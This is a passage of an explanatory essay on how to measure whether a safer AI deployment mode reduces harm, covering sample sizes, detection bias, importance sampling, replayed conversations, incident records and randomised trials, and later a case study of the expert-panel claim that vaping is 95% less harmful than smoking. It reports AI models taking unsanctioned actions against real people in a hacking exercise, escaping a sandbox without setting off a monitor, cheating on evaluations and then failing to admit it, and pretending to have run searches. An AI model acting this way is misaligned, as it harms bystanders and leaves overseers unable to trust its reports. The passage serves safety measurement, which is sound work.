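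A model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. That mistake explains only part of its behaviour, because it also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be hurt.

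Comparing one model with and without an outside check is less vulnerable to this problem than comparing two models, because the model should recognise the test about equally often in both conditions. Some of the problem remains, because a model that behaves well throughout a test gives the check little to catch, so the developer learns little about what the check would do when the model misbehaves.

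### Why rare harms need millions of sessions

Even a perfectly realistic test has to be large enough to detect a difference in risk. Suppose a harm occurs in 1 of every 100,000 sessions in the comparator, and the developer wants to show that the safer mode halves that rate. With n sessions in each mode, the developer expects 0.00001n harms in the comparator and 0.000005n in the safer mode, a difference of 0.000005n.

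Chance makes the observed difference larger or smaller. When harms are rare and independent, the variance of each count is about equal to its expected value, so the standard deviation of the difference is the square root of 0.000015n. At the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of that, which statisticians call 80% power, the expected difference has to be another 0.84 standard deviations higher, or 2.80 in total:

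0.000005n = 2.80 × √(0.000015n)

n = 2.80² × 0.000015 ÷ 0.000005² ≈ 4.7 million

The developer therefore needs about 4.7 million sessions in each mode, and would expect about 47 harms in the original mode and 24 in the safer one. If running and grading a test session costs a dollar, the experiment costs more than nine million dollars. If the harm occurs once in a million sessions, the developer needs ten times as many sessions. For the original harm, showing a 10% reduction instead of a halving would take about 149 million sessions per mode. Showing that a mode halves a harm that occurs in 1 of every 100 sessions takes only about 4,700 sessions per mode, so the size of the test doesn't justify skipping it for common harms.

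### When harms go unnoticed

The calculation above assumes that the developer finds every harm and raises no false alarms. The table shows how the same true halving would appear if either assumption is false.

| What the developer detects | Apparent rates per 100,000 sessions | Apparent reduction | Sessions needed per mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every harm | 1 and 0.5 | 50% | 4.7 million |
| Half of the harms in each mode | 0.5 and 0.25 | 50% | 9.4 million |
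| A tenth of the harms in each mode | 0.1 and 0.05 | 50% | 47 million |
| Every harm, plus a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 sessions | 11 and 10.5 | 4.5% | 67 million |

If the automatic grader misses the same share of harms in both modes, the relative risk stays the same, but the study has to be larger. False alarms hide most of the reduction, but removing them takes fairly little work. In a study of 4.7 million sessions per mode, the grader would flag about 1,000 sessions in total. People could read all of those and discard the false alarms, which would bring the required sample size back to the original.

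If harms are more likely to be detected in one mode than in the other, collecting more sessions won't correct the comparison and will make the developer more confident in a wrong answer. A user who approves every action is watching when the agent deletes the wrong folder, and may complain at once. A user who left the agent to work alone may find out a month later, or never. Suppose the two modes are equally dangerous, but the developer learns of 80% of harms when users approve every action and 40% when the agent works alone. The mode in which the agent works alone will then appear half as dangerous as the other.

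AISI's results suggest that this could also happen when a developer compares an old model with a new one. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the sandbox with the weakest protection, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, and the version tested had its safeguards switched off. A developer that compared models only by counting alerts might mistake the newer model's success at evading the monitor for safer behavior.

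Asking an agent what it did can't replace a good monitor. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating. When asked, the models both described what they had done and said it was wrong in less than half of cases, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer samples

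Researchers can use fewer samples if they deliberately make the harm more common and then correct for the change, a method called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, collect answers from the altered model, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered model. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model, it counts as one thousandth of an answer.

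On five small open models, the resulting estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000, at which 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of much rarer events. They adjust the model's weights to make a chosen event more likely, and need no initial examples of the event. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. In their most easily checked setting, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion.

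Despite that efficiency, the method isn't yet precise enough to express a reduction in risk as a percentage. In tests on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for the rarest events were off by no more than a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude), on average. That is precise enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion failure, but not to show that a safer mode has halved the risk. Both methods also require access to the model's weights, so only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can use them on closed models. And both estimate the risk for a given prompt, so the developer still has to know which prompts people will send.

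Developers can estimate the risk from untested prompts by extrapolating from the worst results in a tested sample. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their paraphrased questions to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, and the forecast fitted well, but the split was random and within a single dataset. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), an earlier study of the same idea, considers only growth in the number of queries, not changes in what people ask, and warns that attackers may adapt to the model.

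Such a forecast can completely miss a new kind of failure, because the curve that the developer fitted to ordinary failures contains no information about it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that this happens when the failure is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use. If a fault shows up once in ten million sessions, a test of 100,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of containing it. In 100 million real sessions, users would encounter it about ten times.

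### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has begun to test new models on past user conversations. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this as an addition to the company's usual safety checks. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the new model write the next response. An automatic grader then measures how often these responses show misbehavior. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on the model's real traffic, so anyone with the data can check how accurate the prediction was.

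Williams and colleagues tried this method on releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the method correctly identified whether it rose or fell in 84% of cases across all types of misbehaviour. For the banned content that the hard prompts also covered, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts. The method's estimates of the rate were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

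The researchers wrote down their hypotheses before looking at the real rates for GPT-5.4, and one of them failed. Overall, the replays predicted those rates no better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2, partly because many of the rates had barely moved.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live product, which OpenAI says it has since addressed. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

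Even errors of that size could make a comparison between two modes misleading. If each mode's estimated rate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, a true 50% reduction could appear as anything from an 88% reduction to a doubling. The error should be smaller in practice, because a flaw in the replay system will often push both rates in the same direction and partly cancel when the developer divides one by the other. OpenAI could show how much of the error cancels by publishing its predicted and real relative risks side by side.

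Replay works best when the modes differ only in the model. It regenerates a single response, so it can't show how a user would have reacted to a slower or more cautious system. Agents are harder to replay because an action may depend on files and websites that have changed since. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the agent's tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and a store of past tool responses. When a GPT-5.4-based judge had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Replay still can't reliably detect rare harms, because a million replays will probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations.

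A smaller company can use simulation to reject bad versions and then measure the rest in real use. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, does this with its customer-service agents. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes and has caught broken tool calls before they reached customers. But by the rule of three, 100 conversations without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 3%, so Nubank is right to base the final decision on live results.

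### Tests by outsiders

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated their method on 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In 63.9% of comparisons, the method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, which is better than chance but too weak to support a percentage for the difference in risk. The test covered only OpenAI's models.

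Outsiders can also write their own tests. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, so Astra's rate was about 80% lower.

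None of these figures measures how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Gray Swan points out that agents get many chances to cheat each day. If an agent had five chances a day like those in the test, a 4.1% rate would mean a dishonest action about every five days, and a 0.8% rate would mean one about every 25 days. The 80% reduction would carry over only if the chances agents get in ordinary use resemble the 25 scenarios. Another outside test, CheatBench from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, put Opus 5.5 at 11% and every other model at 39% or more, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. So any OpenAI model in CheatBench did much worse than Opus 5.5, the reverse of the order in Gray Swan's test. Both tests may be sound, but they evidently measure different things.

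### What the existing records count

Developers could check their test results against a good record of harm in real use. As of late 2026, four kinds of record come closest to being one.

Public databases collect AI incidents mainly from the news. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports and editors to group them, while the OECD's monitor automatically extracts incidents from news stories. Both are useful for learning what can go wrong, but an agent that deletes someone's photos seldom makes the news. A rise in the count may only mean that more people use AI or that journalists have become more interested in it. Journalists rarely report which mode the user had chosen, and never how many sessions went well.

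California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These include only deaths or injuries resulting from loss of control or theft of a model, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A deleted database or a bad answer to someone in crisis wouldn't qualify. The report must give the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, but not how much the model was used or in which deployment mode. The reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027.

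The EU has a lower threshold for reporting. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, which include a death, serious harm to someone's health and serious damage to property, even when the model contributed only indirectly. Under the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, reports should include the chain of events and an analysis of the cause, including any safeguard that failed. These details could reveal which deployment mode was in use. However, the reports go to regulators, and companies don't have to include how many sessions in each mode passed without an incident.

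California also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for managing severe risks, and signatories of the EU code must supply theirs to the AI Office (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Frameworks describe what a company plans to do, so even a perfect one would not show how much harm had occurred.

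Companies' usage studies measure exposure. OpenAI and Anthropic have sorted large samples of conversations by topic or task, which shows what people use the products for but not what went wrong. Some of their other publications come closer to measuring risk in use. The figure of 35.2 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 is a rate from a product in actual use. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code also include the deployment mode, but not the harm per ordinary session.

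The most complete public record of harm by an AI agent may be the one from AISI's hacking exercise. Anthropic reports the exposure (43 runs), the number in which the model took unsanctioned actions (nine), and the mode (internet access on, usual cyber safeguards off). Two organisations then investigated the cause. Readers still can't calculate a relative risk from this record, because there was no matching set of runs with the safeguards on.

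| Record | What it counts | Exposure | Mode | Severity | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Harms and near misses, mostly from the news | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes, second-hand |
| California incident reports | Catastrophic harm and a few other extreme events | No | Not required | Only by meeting the threshold | Brief description |
| EU incident reports | Deaths, serious injuries and other serious harm | No | Perhaps, if a safeguard failed | Yes | Yes |
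| Company usage studies | Conversations by topic or task | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Anthropic on the AISI exercise | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Dividing incidents from the news by sessions from a usage study gives an unreliable rate of harm, because the news leaves out most harms and the study may cover different products and months. A developer could do much better with one table, updated every quarter, that lists sessions and confirmed harms for each mode, with the harms split by severity.

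### A trial that would settle the question

Such a table would still leave the problem that users choose their own modes, which random assignment removes. To find out whether a new action check makes its coding agent safer, a developer could randomly divide accounts into two groups and switch the check on by default in only one. Where colleagues share files, it should assign whole companies rather than individual accounts, because an accident in one person's session may destroy another's work. Both groups need to use the same model throughout and receive any update on the same day.

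Some people will change the setting. The developer should still compare everyone it assigned to one default with everyone it assigned to the other, because dropping the switchers would bring back the original bias. Keeping them makes the measured effect smaller. If the check halves the harm but one in five users in each group switches to the other mode, the harm rate will be only 33% lower in the group that has the check on by default. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, the trial would then need about 13 million sessions per group instead of 4.7 million. The 33% is the effect of changing the default. Estimating the effect of the check itself requires adjusting for the share of users who switched.

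A staggered rollout is easier for a company to accept, since everyone eventually gets the safer mode. The developer randomly assigns each account a week to get the mode, then compares accounts that have it with accounts still waiting each week. This is much better than turning the mode on for everyone and comparing June with July, because a model update or a new kind of attack may have arrived in between. But the comparison ends when the last accounts switch, so a four-week rollout will miss the loss of a backup if people take two months to notice it.

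Before the trial starts, the developer should publish the main harm it will count, how graders will recognise it, the unit of exposure and the date counting stops. Otherwise it can look at twenty outcomes and report only the one that fell most. Williams and colleagues show that a company can do this. They fixed their predictions and grading methods in advance and reported the hypothesis that failed.

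Follow-up has to be equally thorough in both groups. Graders should not know which group a session came from, and they should also review a random sample of unflagged sessions. A short survey some weeks later, sent to former users too, would catch damage that people found after the session ended. Outside researchers should be able to recalculate the result from each group's session counts and graded outcomes. They could do this on the company's machines, with names and file contents removed, so privacy is a poor reason to refuse them access.

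This is manageable for common harms. Showing a fall from 2 in 100 sessions to 1 in 100 takes about 2,300 sessions in each group, few enough for people to read every one. For the harm that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, a developer would need about 470,000 accounts in each group at ten sessions per account, which only the largest companies could do. The number would be higher if some users are much more accident-prone than others.

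### Who bears the risk of a trial

A trial like this leaves some people in a mode that the developer suspects is more dangerous. Medical researchers generally accept random assignment only when there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better. A developer with a moderately promising test result is in that position. If it already has strong evidence that a safeguard prevents serious injuries, it should give the safeguard to everyone, even though it will then never know the exact percentage by which the safeguard reduces them.

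The case for a staggered rollout is stronger if the company couldn't have switched everyone at once, because the people who wait then lose nothing through the trial, and a random order is as fair as any other. Those waiting should remain free to turn the safer mode on themselves. An independent committee should review the results as they come in and stop the trial if one group is clearly worse off, as the investigators in the heart-rhythm trial did. The company has to plan these reviews in advance and require stronger evidence at each one than a single test would need, because a test repeated every week will sooner or later reach significance at the 5% level by chance.

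Consent is a harder problem. Companies routinely compare versions of their products without asking users. Few people would object to this in a trial of two ways to prevent lost files, but many would if the subjects were suicidal. Facebook drew wide criticism in 2014 after it published an experiment in which it had changed the emotional tone of almost 700,000 people's news feeds without asking for their specific consent. For trials of how a chatbot responds to distress, a developer should have an ethics board review the plan and ask for volunteers, even though volunteers may differ from other users.

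Some of the people at risk aren't users. An agent with weaker safeguards may email strangers or break into a company that has never heard of the trial, and the people affected can't consent. Those affected by Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise hadn't consented either. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. This protects bystanders, but it also makes the tests less like real use and probably easier for a model to recognise.

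## Percentages from expert judgement: the claim that vaping is 95% less harmful

A developer that can't run such a trial, or can't wait for the result, may ask experts to estimate the reduction instead. The most disputed estimate of this kind is about vaping. In August 2015, Public Health England (PHE), then England's public health agency, announced that e-cigarettes were around 95% less harmful than smoking. E-cigarettes had been on sale for less than ten years, so nobody could have measured cancer rates among lifelong vapers. The figure came from a panel of twelve people who met in London for two days in July 2013.

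### How the panel got to 4 out of 100

The Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, a body founded by the psychiatrist David Nutt, chose the panel. Nutt, Phillips and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach*, describe how it worked. MCDA stands for multi-criteria decision analysis, a method for combining different kinds of harm into one number. The panel:

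1. chose 12 products, from cigarettes to nicotine patches, and agreed to judge their average harm worldwide;
2. chose 14 criteria, of which seven were harms to the user (such as fatal disease, dependence and lost income) and seven were harms to others (such as second-hand smoke, crime and economic cost);
3. scored every product on every criterion, giving 100 to the most harmful product and 0 for no harm, so that a product scoring 50 was meant to be half as harmful as one scoring 100;
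4. weighted the criteria by asking how large the gap was between the most and least harmful products, and how much that gap mattered;
5. multiplied each score by its weight and added up the results;
6. looked for inconsistencies, and tested how far the totals moved when the scores and weights changed.

In the fourth step, called swing weighting, the panel compared the largest gap among the harms to users, which was in ill health, with the largest gap among the harms to others, which was in economic cost. It judged that the gap in economic cost mattered 70% as much as the gap in ill health. A computer program then scaled all the weights to add up to 100, which gave harms to users 67 points and harms to others 33.

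Cigarettes scored 99.6 overall, e-cigarettes about 4, and nicotine patches, sprays and gum about 2. The 95% figure comes only from the harms to users, on which e-cigarettes scored about 5% as high as cigarettes.

The overall score does not measure risk per user, because the criteria for harm to others took account of how many people in the world used each product. Far fewer people smoke small cigars than cigarettes, and small cigars' total was only about two thirds as high, even though they got the same maximum score for fatal disease, ill health and dependence. E-cigarettes were still a niche product in 2013, and could have scored worse on the criteria for harm to others just by becoming popular. An AI developer that used this method could rate a mode as safer partly because few customers had switched it on.

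Counting only the harms to users avoids most of that problem, but the result still isn't a risk of disease or death, because it also includes dependence, lost jobs and damaged relationships.

### What happens when the weights change

In an invented example with three criteria, cigarettes score 100 on each. Three panels agree on every score for e-cigarettes and disagree only about how much each harm matters.

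| | E-cigarette score | Panel A's weights | Panel B's weights | Panel C's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 3 | 70 | 50 | 90 |
| Dependence | 50 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Harm to others | 2 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Weighted total | | 7.5 | 16.9 | 5.3 |
| Less harmful than cigarettes by | | 92.5% | 83.1% | 94.7% |

Panel A's total is 0.70 × 3 + 0.10 × 50 + 0.20 × 2 = 7.5. Panel B thinks addiction is a serious harm even when it doesn't make anyone ill, and that opinion alone more than doubles the total. With these scores, a panel could get any reduction between 50% and 98% by choosing different weights.

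All three panels would still rank cigarettes as far more harmful. Nutt, Phillips and colleagues' reply to critics, *E-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking* (2016), describes the results as very robust to imprecise data and to the few disagreements among the experts. This is easier to believe of the ranking than of the percentage, because a small change in a low score has a large relative effect. If the panel's 5% for users should have been 10%, the advertised reduction would fall only from 95% to 90%, but the harm to vapers would be double the estimate. Readers can't easily check how robust the percentage is, since the original paper lists cigarette scores for each criterion but shows e-cigarette scores only as bands in a bar chart.

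Nutt and colleagues wrote that even with perfect data, the weights would depend on value judgements. They suggested a public consultation because politicians and the public might weight the harms differently. An AI developer has the same problem if it combines deleted files, leaked passwords and bad medical advice into a single percentage. A hospital and a games studio would want different weights, so the developer should publish a separate figure for each harm and let them apply their own.

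### From the workshop to the headline

PHE commissioned a review of the evidence from academics at King's College London and Queen Mary University of London. The resulting report, *E-cigarettes* (McNeill, Brose and colleagues, 2015), covers much more than the panel's work, but its figure for relative harm came from the panel. The Lancet, a medical journal, found that the safety chapter supported the figure with two references, Nutt's paper and a briefing for a parliamentary group on pharmacy. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Did Public Health England get it right over e-cigarettes?*, the briefing itself cited Nutt's paper. A reader who saw two references could easily have thought that two groups had reached the same figure independently.

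The table follows the number from the paper to the news.

| Where it appeared | How it was put | Qualification given with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nutt and colleagues, 2014 | About 4% of the harm of cigarettes | Little hard evidence on most criteria; no formal criterion for choosing experts |
| Executive summary of the review | 4% overall, 5% for users | The evidence was "still developing" |
| Key messages of the review | "around 95% safer than smoking" | An "expert estimate" |
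| Foreword by PHE's chief executive | "95% less harmful to your health" | "best estimates" |
| PHE's press release, headline | "around 95% less harmful than tobacco" | An estimate from a "landmark review" |
| BBC, as The Lancet quoted it | "95% less harmful than tobacco" | None |

The panel's two main caveats were gone by the second row, except for a hint of the first in the executive summary. Someone who read only the press release, Public Health England's *E-cigarettes around 95% less harmful than tobacco estimates landmark review*, would not have learned that the figure came from a workshop, that the workshop had taken place two years earlier, or that the figure depended on how twelve people had weighed disease against dependence. The key messages also changed "less harmful" to "safer".

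The panel had compared e-cigarettes with cigarettes, but the headline changed the comparison to tobacco, which also includes products such as snus, a Swedish oral tobacco. Snus scored 5 for harm and e-cigarettes scored 4, so e-cigarettes would be only about 20% less harmful than snus, and even that figure depends on rounding.

PHE had a serious reason to want a simple number. Its press release reported that 22.1% of people in a 2015 survey thought e-cigarettes were at least as harmful as smoking, up from 8.1% in 2013, and that another 22.7% didn't know. If smokers don't switch because they wrongly believe they would gain nothing, some of them will die as a result. But PHE could have corrected that belief without a percentage as precise as 95%, by saying that vaping is "much less harmful, though nobody yet knows the long-term risk".

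### Objections to the evidence and the panel

Within ten days, The Lancet published an editorial saying that PHE's main conclusion rested on an "extraordinarily flimsy foundation" (O'Dowd, 2015, *Leading journal questions Public Health England's stance on e-cigarettes*). The editorial, reposted in full by the Southeast Asian tobacco-control alliance SEATCA in *E-cigarettes*, complained that the panel had almost no evidence of harm to work with, that its members had no "prespecified expertise in tobacco control", and that some had financial interests.

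The complaint about expertise goes too far. Nutt and colleagues had admitted that they used no formal criterion for recruiting experts, but that doesn't mean the panel lacked expertise. It included a toxicologist, specialists in nicotine addiction and the policy director of ASH, a British anti-smoking charity. In their reply, they point out that the members had together published over 300 relevant scientific papers.

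On evidence, they reply that researchers know a great deal about cigarettes, and that the lack of serious harm among millions of vapers since 2006 is itself evidence. The second argument works for poisoning and other harms that appear quickly, but not for cancer. Someone who starts smoking at 20 is very unlikely to have lung cancer at 27, so a seven-year test would also have missed the cancer risk from cigarettes.

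They also insist that the panel gave expert judgements, not opinions, and offer a good example. The panel gave cigarettes a low score for deaths directly from overdose, because smoking hardly ever causes them. It gave e-cigarettes a higher score, because a person could get at the nicotine liquid in the cartridge. The panel was evidently reasoning about each criterion rather than giving e-cigarettes low scores on everything, but the example shows that it had to infer a lot.

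Nutt's paper disclosed most of the relevant financial interests. One panellist had consulted for an e-cigarette distributor. The journal's editors added a note that another had connections with Nicoventures, an e-cigarette company associated with British American Tobacco. An Italian anti-smoking league supported the research, and The Lancet reported that the panellist who had consulted for the distributor was also the league's chief scientific adviser. The main funder, Euroswiss Health, told the panel that it took no money from tobacco or e-cigarette companies.

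In the BMJ that September, Martin McKee and Simon Capewell, two professors of public health, argued that questions remained about both benefits and harms, and that local health officials needed advice "free from any suspicion of influence by vested interests". McNeill, Brose and colleagues (2015) called this offensive in *Ann McNeill and colleagues reply to Martin McKee and Simon Capewell*. They wrote that they had never taken money from the tobacco or e-cigarette industries, and that their critics were not experts in the field. PHE similarly told The Grocer, a trade magazine, that it had commissioned the review from independent academics and paid for it.

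Those answers resolve the complaint about conflicts of interest for the people who repeated the number. But the complaint was also about the panel that produced it, and a later review by independent people doesn't make that panel independent.

A neutral facilitator made panel members defend their scores with studies or experience, and Nutt and colleagues say this made it impossible for any one biased person to have much influence. That may well be true, but it is less reassuring if most of the panel leaned the same way before the meeting, because then nobody in the room would have asked them to defend their scores. Checking how the total changes with the panel's own disagreements can't reveal a shared leaning either, since people with a different view wouldn't have been there to disagree.

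### What the chemicals can and can't show

PHE's better argument was about chemistry. Public Health England's *E-cigarettes* (2015), its September reply to the critics, explained that most of the harmful constituents of smoke are absent from vapour, and that the rest are mostly at less than 5% of their level in smoke, often at a hundredth or a thousandth. This evidence is independent of the workshop, and it is strong evidence that vaping is much less harmful than smoking. Even Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), an American group that wants tight restrictions on e-cigarettes, now accepts that their emissions contain markedly lower levels of harmful constituents than smoke does.

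However, 5% of the chemicals needn't mean 5% of the harm. Hackshaw and colleagues found in 2018 that people who smoke one cigarette a day, 5% of what a twenty-a-day smoker smokes, have roughly half the added risk of heart disease. This shows why a chemical measurement is only a proxy outcome, and a worse one for heart disease than for cancer. It doesn't show that vapers have half of a smoker's added risk, because vapour isn't diluted smoke and contains no carbon monoxide from burning tobacco.

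The same reply was clearer about the stakes than the headline. PHE wrote that a risk as high as 5% would be a big step down for smokers but a sizeable increase for people who had never smoked. It also said that smoking kills one in two lifelong smokers. If the 5% applied directly to deaths, which the panel never claimed, vaping would kill about 1 in 40 lifelong vapers.

### Can an old estimate describe a new device?

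By 2020, the panel's estimate was more than six years old. Eissenberg, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2020) argued in *Invalidity of an Oft-Cited Estimate of the Relative Harms of Electronic Cigarettes* that it no longer applied, partly because some newer devices were 10 to 20 times as powerful as those on sale in 2013. They also cited changes in the liquids, new signs of harm, wider use, and evidence that people who vape are more likely to take up smoking later. They called the figure a "factoid", meaning unreliable information that people accept because they hear it so often. Glantz (2020), a prominent critic of e-cigarettes, quotes their conclusion in a supportive post, *The e-cig emperor is naked*.

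Clive Bates, a former director of ASH who supports vaping as a substitute for smoking, replied that none of this addressed the 95% figure. Tobacco Reporter's *'95-percent' claim stands* summarises the argument that a critic who wants to refute a claim that vaping has at most 5% of smoking's risk has to give some reason to think the risk is higher, and that Eissenberg and colleagues did not compare any risks.

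Bates is right about the logic. Showing that vapour damages cells, or even that it gives some people cancer, doesn't show that it does more than 5% of the harm of smoking. By the rough arithmetic above, a product could kill 1 in 40 of its lifelong users and still be 95% less harmful than cigarettes. Glantz cites an experiment in which e-cigarette vapour caused lung and bladder tumours in mice, which is evidence of a hazard but doesn't show how harmful vaping is relative to smoking. Eissenberg and colleagues themselves had little doubt that people who only vape are unlikely to die of lung cancer from two of the main groups of carcinogens in smoke, because vapour contains hardly any of them.

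Bates is also right that some of the objections are about harm across the population rather than harm to each person who vapes. If vaping leads teenagers to smoke, it could increase the total harm even though vaping itself is no more harmful than before.

Showing that the 95% figure lacks support doesn't require proof that the risk is above 5%. Eissenberg and colleagues challenged where the estimate came from and whether it fitted current products, and their point about products is a good one. A more powerful device could deliver more toxic chemicals per puff, or it could satisfy the user with fewer puffs. We can't tell which from the panel's score, because the panel had not seen the device.

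In the version Bates was defending, PHE's "around 95%" from 2015 had become "at least 95%". This change turned a best guess, which could be wrong in either direction, into an upper limit on how harmful vaping could be, which needs much stronger evidence. The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for British doctors, also judged in 2016 that vaping's long-term harm was unlikely to exceed 5% of smoking's, but it had no long-term disease data either.

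### Measuring exposure and disease

Other experts reached very different figures. ASH quotes a 2018 report by the US National Academies that gives a range from 5% (the Royal College) to 30–50% (Glantz) of the harm of smoking, with most agreement around the lower end.

Biomarkers, the traces that toxic chemicals leave in blood, urine and breath, can make estimates less reliant on judgement. A 2021 calculation used studies comparing people who only vaped with people who only smoked. The vapers' levels were 28% of the smokers' for chemicals linked to lung disease, 42% for those linked to cancer and 35% for those linked to heart disease. Weighting these percentages by how much ill health each disease causes among smokers gave an overall figure of 33%.

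The researchers called that result a likely upper limit, so it does not necessarily refute the 95% claim. They had to assume that a third as much of the measured chemicals causes a third as much disease. Smoke contains more than 7,000 chemicals, while the best count they found for vapour was just over 80, so measuring a few markers probably misses more of the harm from smoking than from vaping. They also had only five studies, and in two of them people had vaped for a few days or less.

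The table shows how far apart these estimates are. Its last column is calculated from PHE's figure of 50 deaths per 100 lifelong smokers, on the assumption that deaths scale with overall harm.

| Basis of the estimate | Harm compared with smoking | Reduction | Implied deaths per 100 lifelong vapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutt's panel, harms to users | 5% | 95% | 2.5 |
| Biomarkers, as a likely upper limit | 33% | 67% | 17 |
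| Glantz | 30–50% | 50–70% | 15 to 25 |

Disease rates would be better evidence than any of these, but the available surveys are hard to interpret. In 2024, Glantz and others pooled many of them and found that the odds of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were 47% lower among vapers than among smokers, but found no clear difference for heart disease or stroke.

A 47% fall in the odds of COPD means the harm falls by more than 47%, because people who neither smoke nor vape also get COPD. Suppose a smoker's odds are four times those of a non-user. A vaper's odds are then 0.53 × 4, or 2.1 times those of a non-user. Smoking adds 3 to the baseline of 1 and vaping adds 1.1, so vaping does 37% as much harm as smoking, a reduction of 63%.

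Even that figure would probably overstate the harm of vaping. Nearly all adult vapers in Britain in 2015 were smokers or former smokers, and lungs damaged by smoking don't recover fully after someone quits. If a man with COPD smoked for thirty years and has vaped for two, a survey will count him as a vaper with COPD. Vapers who never smoked would make a better comparison, but most are young and decades away from the age at which these diseases are common.

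The official English review in 2022, again led by McNeill, had far more studies to draw on than the 2015 review. It found that vapers had much lower exposure than smokers to chemicals linked to cancer, lung disease and heart disease, but similar or higher exposure compared with people who used no nicotine. The reviewers judged that "at least 95% less harmful" was still broadly accurate over the short and medium term, but suggested that it might now be better to say that vaping poses a small fraction of the risks of smoking. Public Health England had already led with nearly the same words in 2018, in *PHE publishes independent expert e-cigarettes evidence review*.

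The evidence that vaping is much less harmful than smoking is very good and doesn't depend on the workshop. But the evidence for 95% in particular, rather than 85% or 98%, was always weak.

### Who is on the panel, and how far apart they are

An AI developer that wants a percentage for a harm too rare or too slow to measure could end up with a number like this one, and the number would depend heavily on which experts it invited. Suppose eleven experts think that a product does 5% of the harm of the alternative, and one thinks it does 40%. Their average is about 8%, which becomes "92% less harmful" in a press release. If four of the twelve hold the higher view, the average is about 17%, and the claim becomes "83% less harmful". A developer that picks its own panel therefore has much control over the answer, even if every member is honest. It should publish the selection rules beforehand and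 let its critics nominate some of the members.

An average can also hide disagreement. Twelve people who all say 5% have the same average as ten who say 0% and two who say 30%, but two people in the second group are warning the developer that something may be badly wrong. Nutt's paper gives the scores the group agreed on, without the spread of individual views. Private written estimates from each expert before and after the discussion would have shown whether they agreed from the start or persuaded one another.

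Nutt and colleagues argue that a well-run group outperforms its members. That may be true, but they report no test of their own group. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who specialises in expert judgement, developed a way to test such groups. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers questions whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate, a lower limit that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and an upper limit that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

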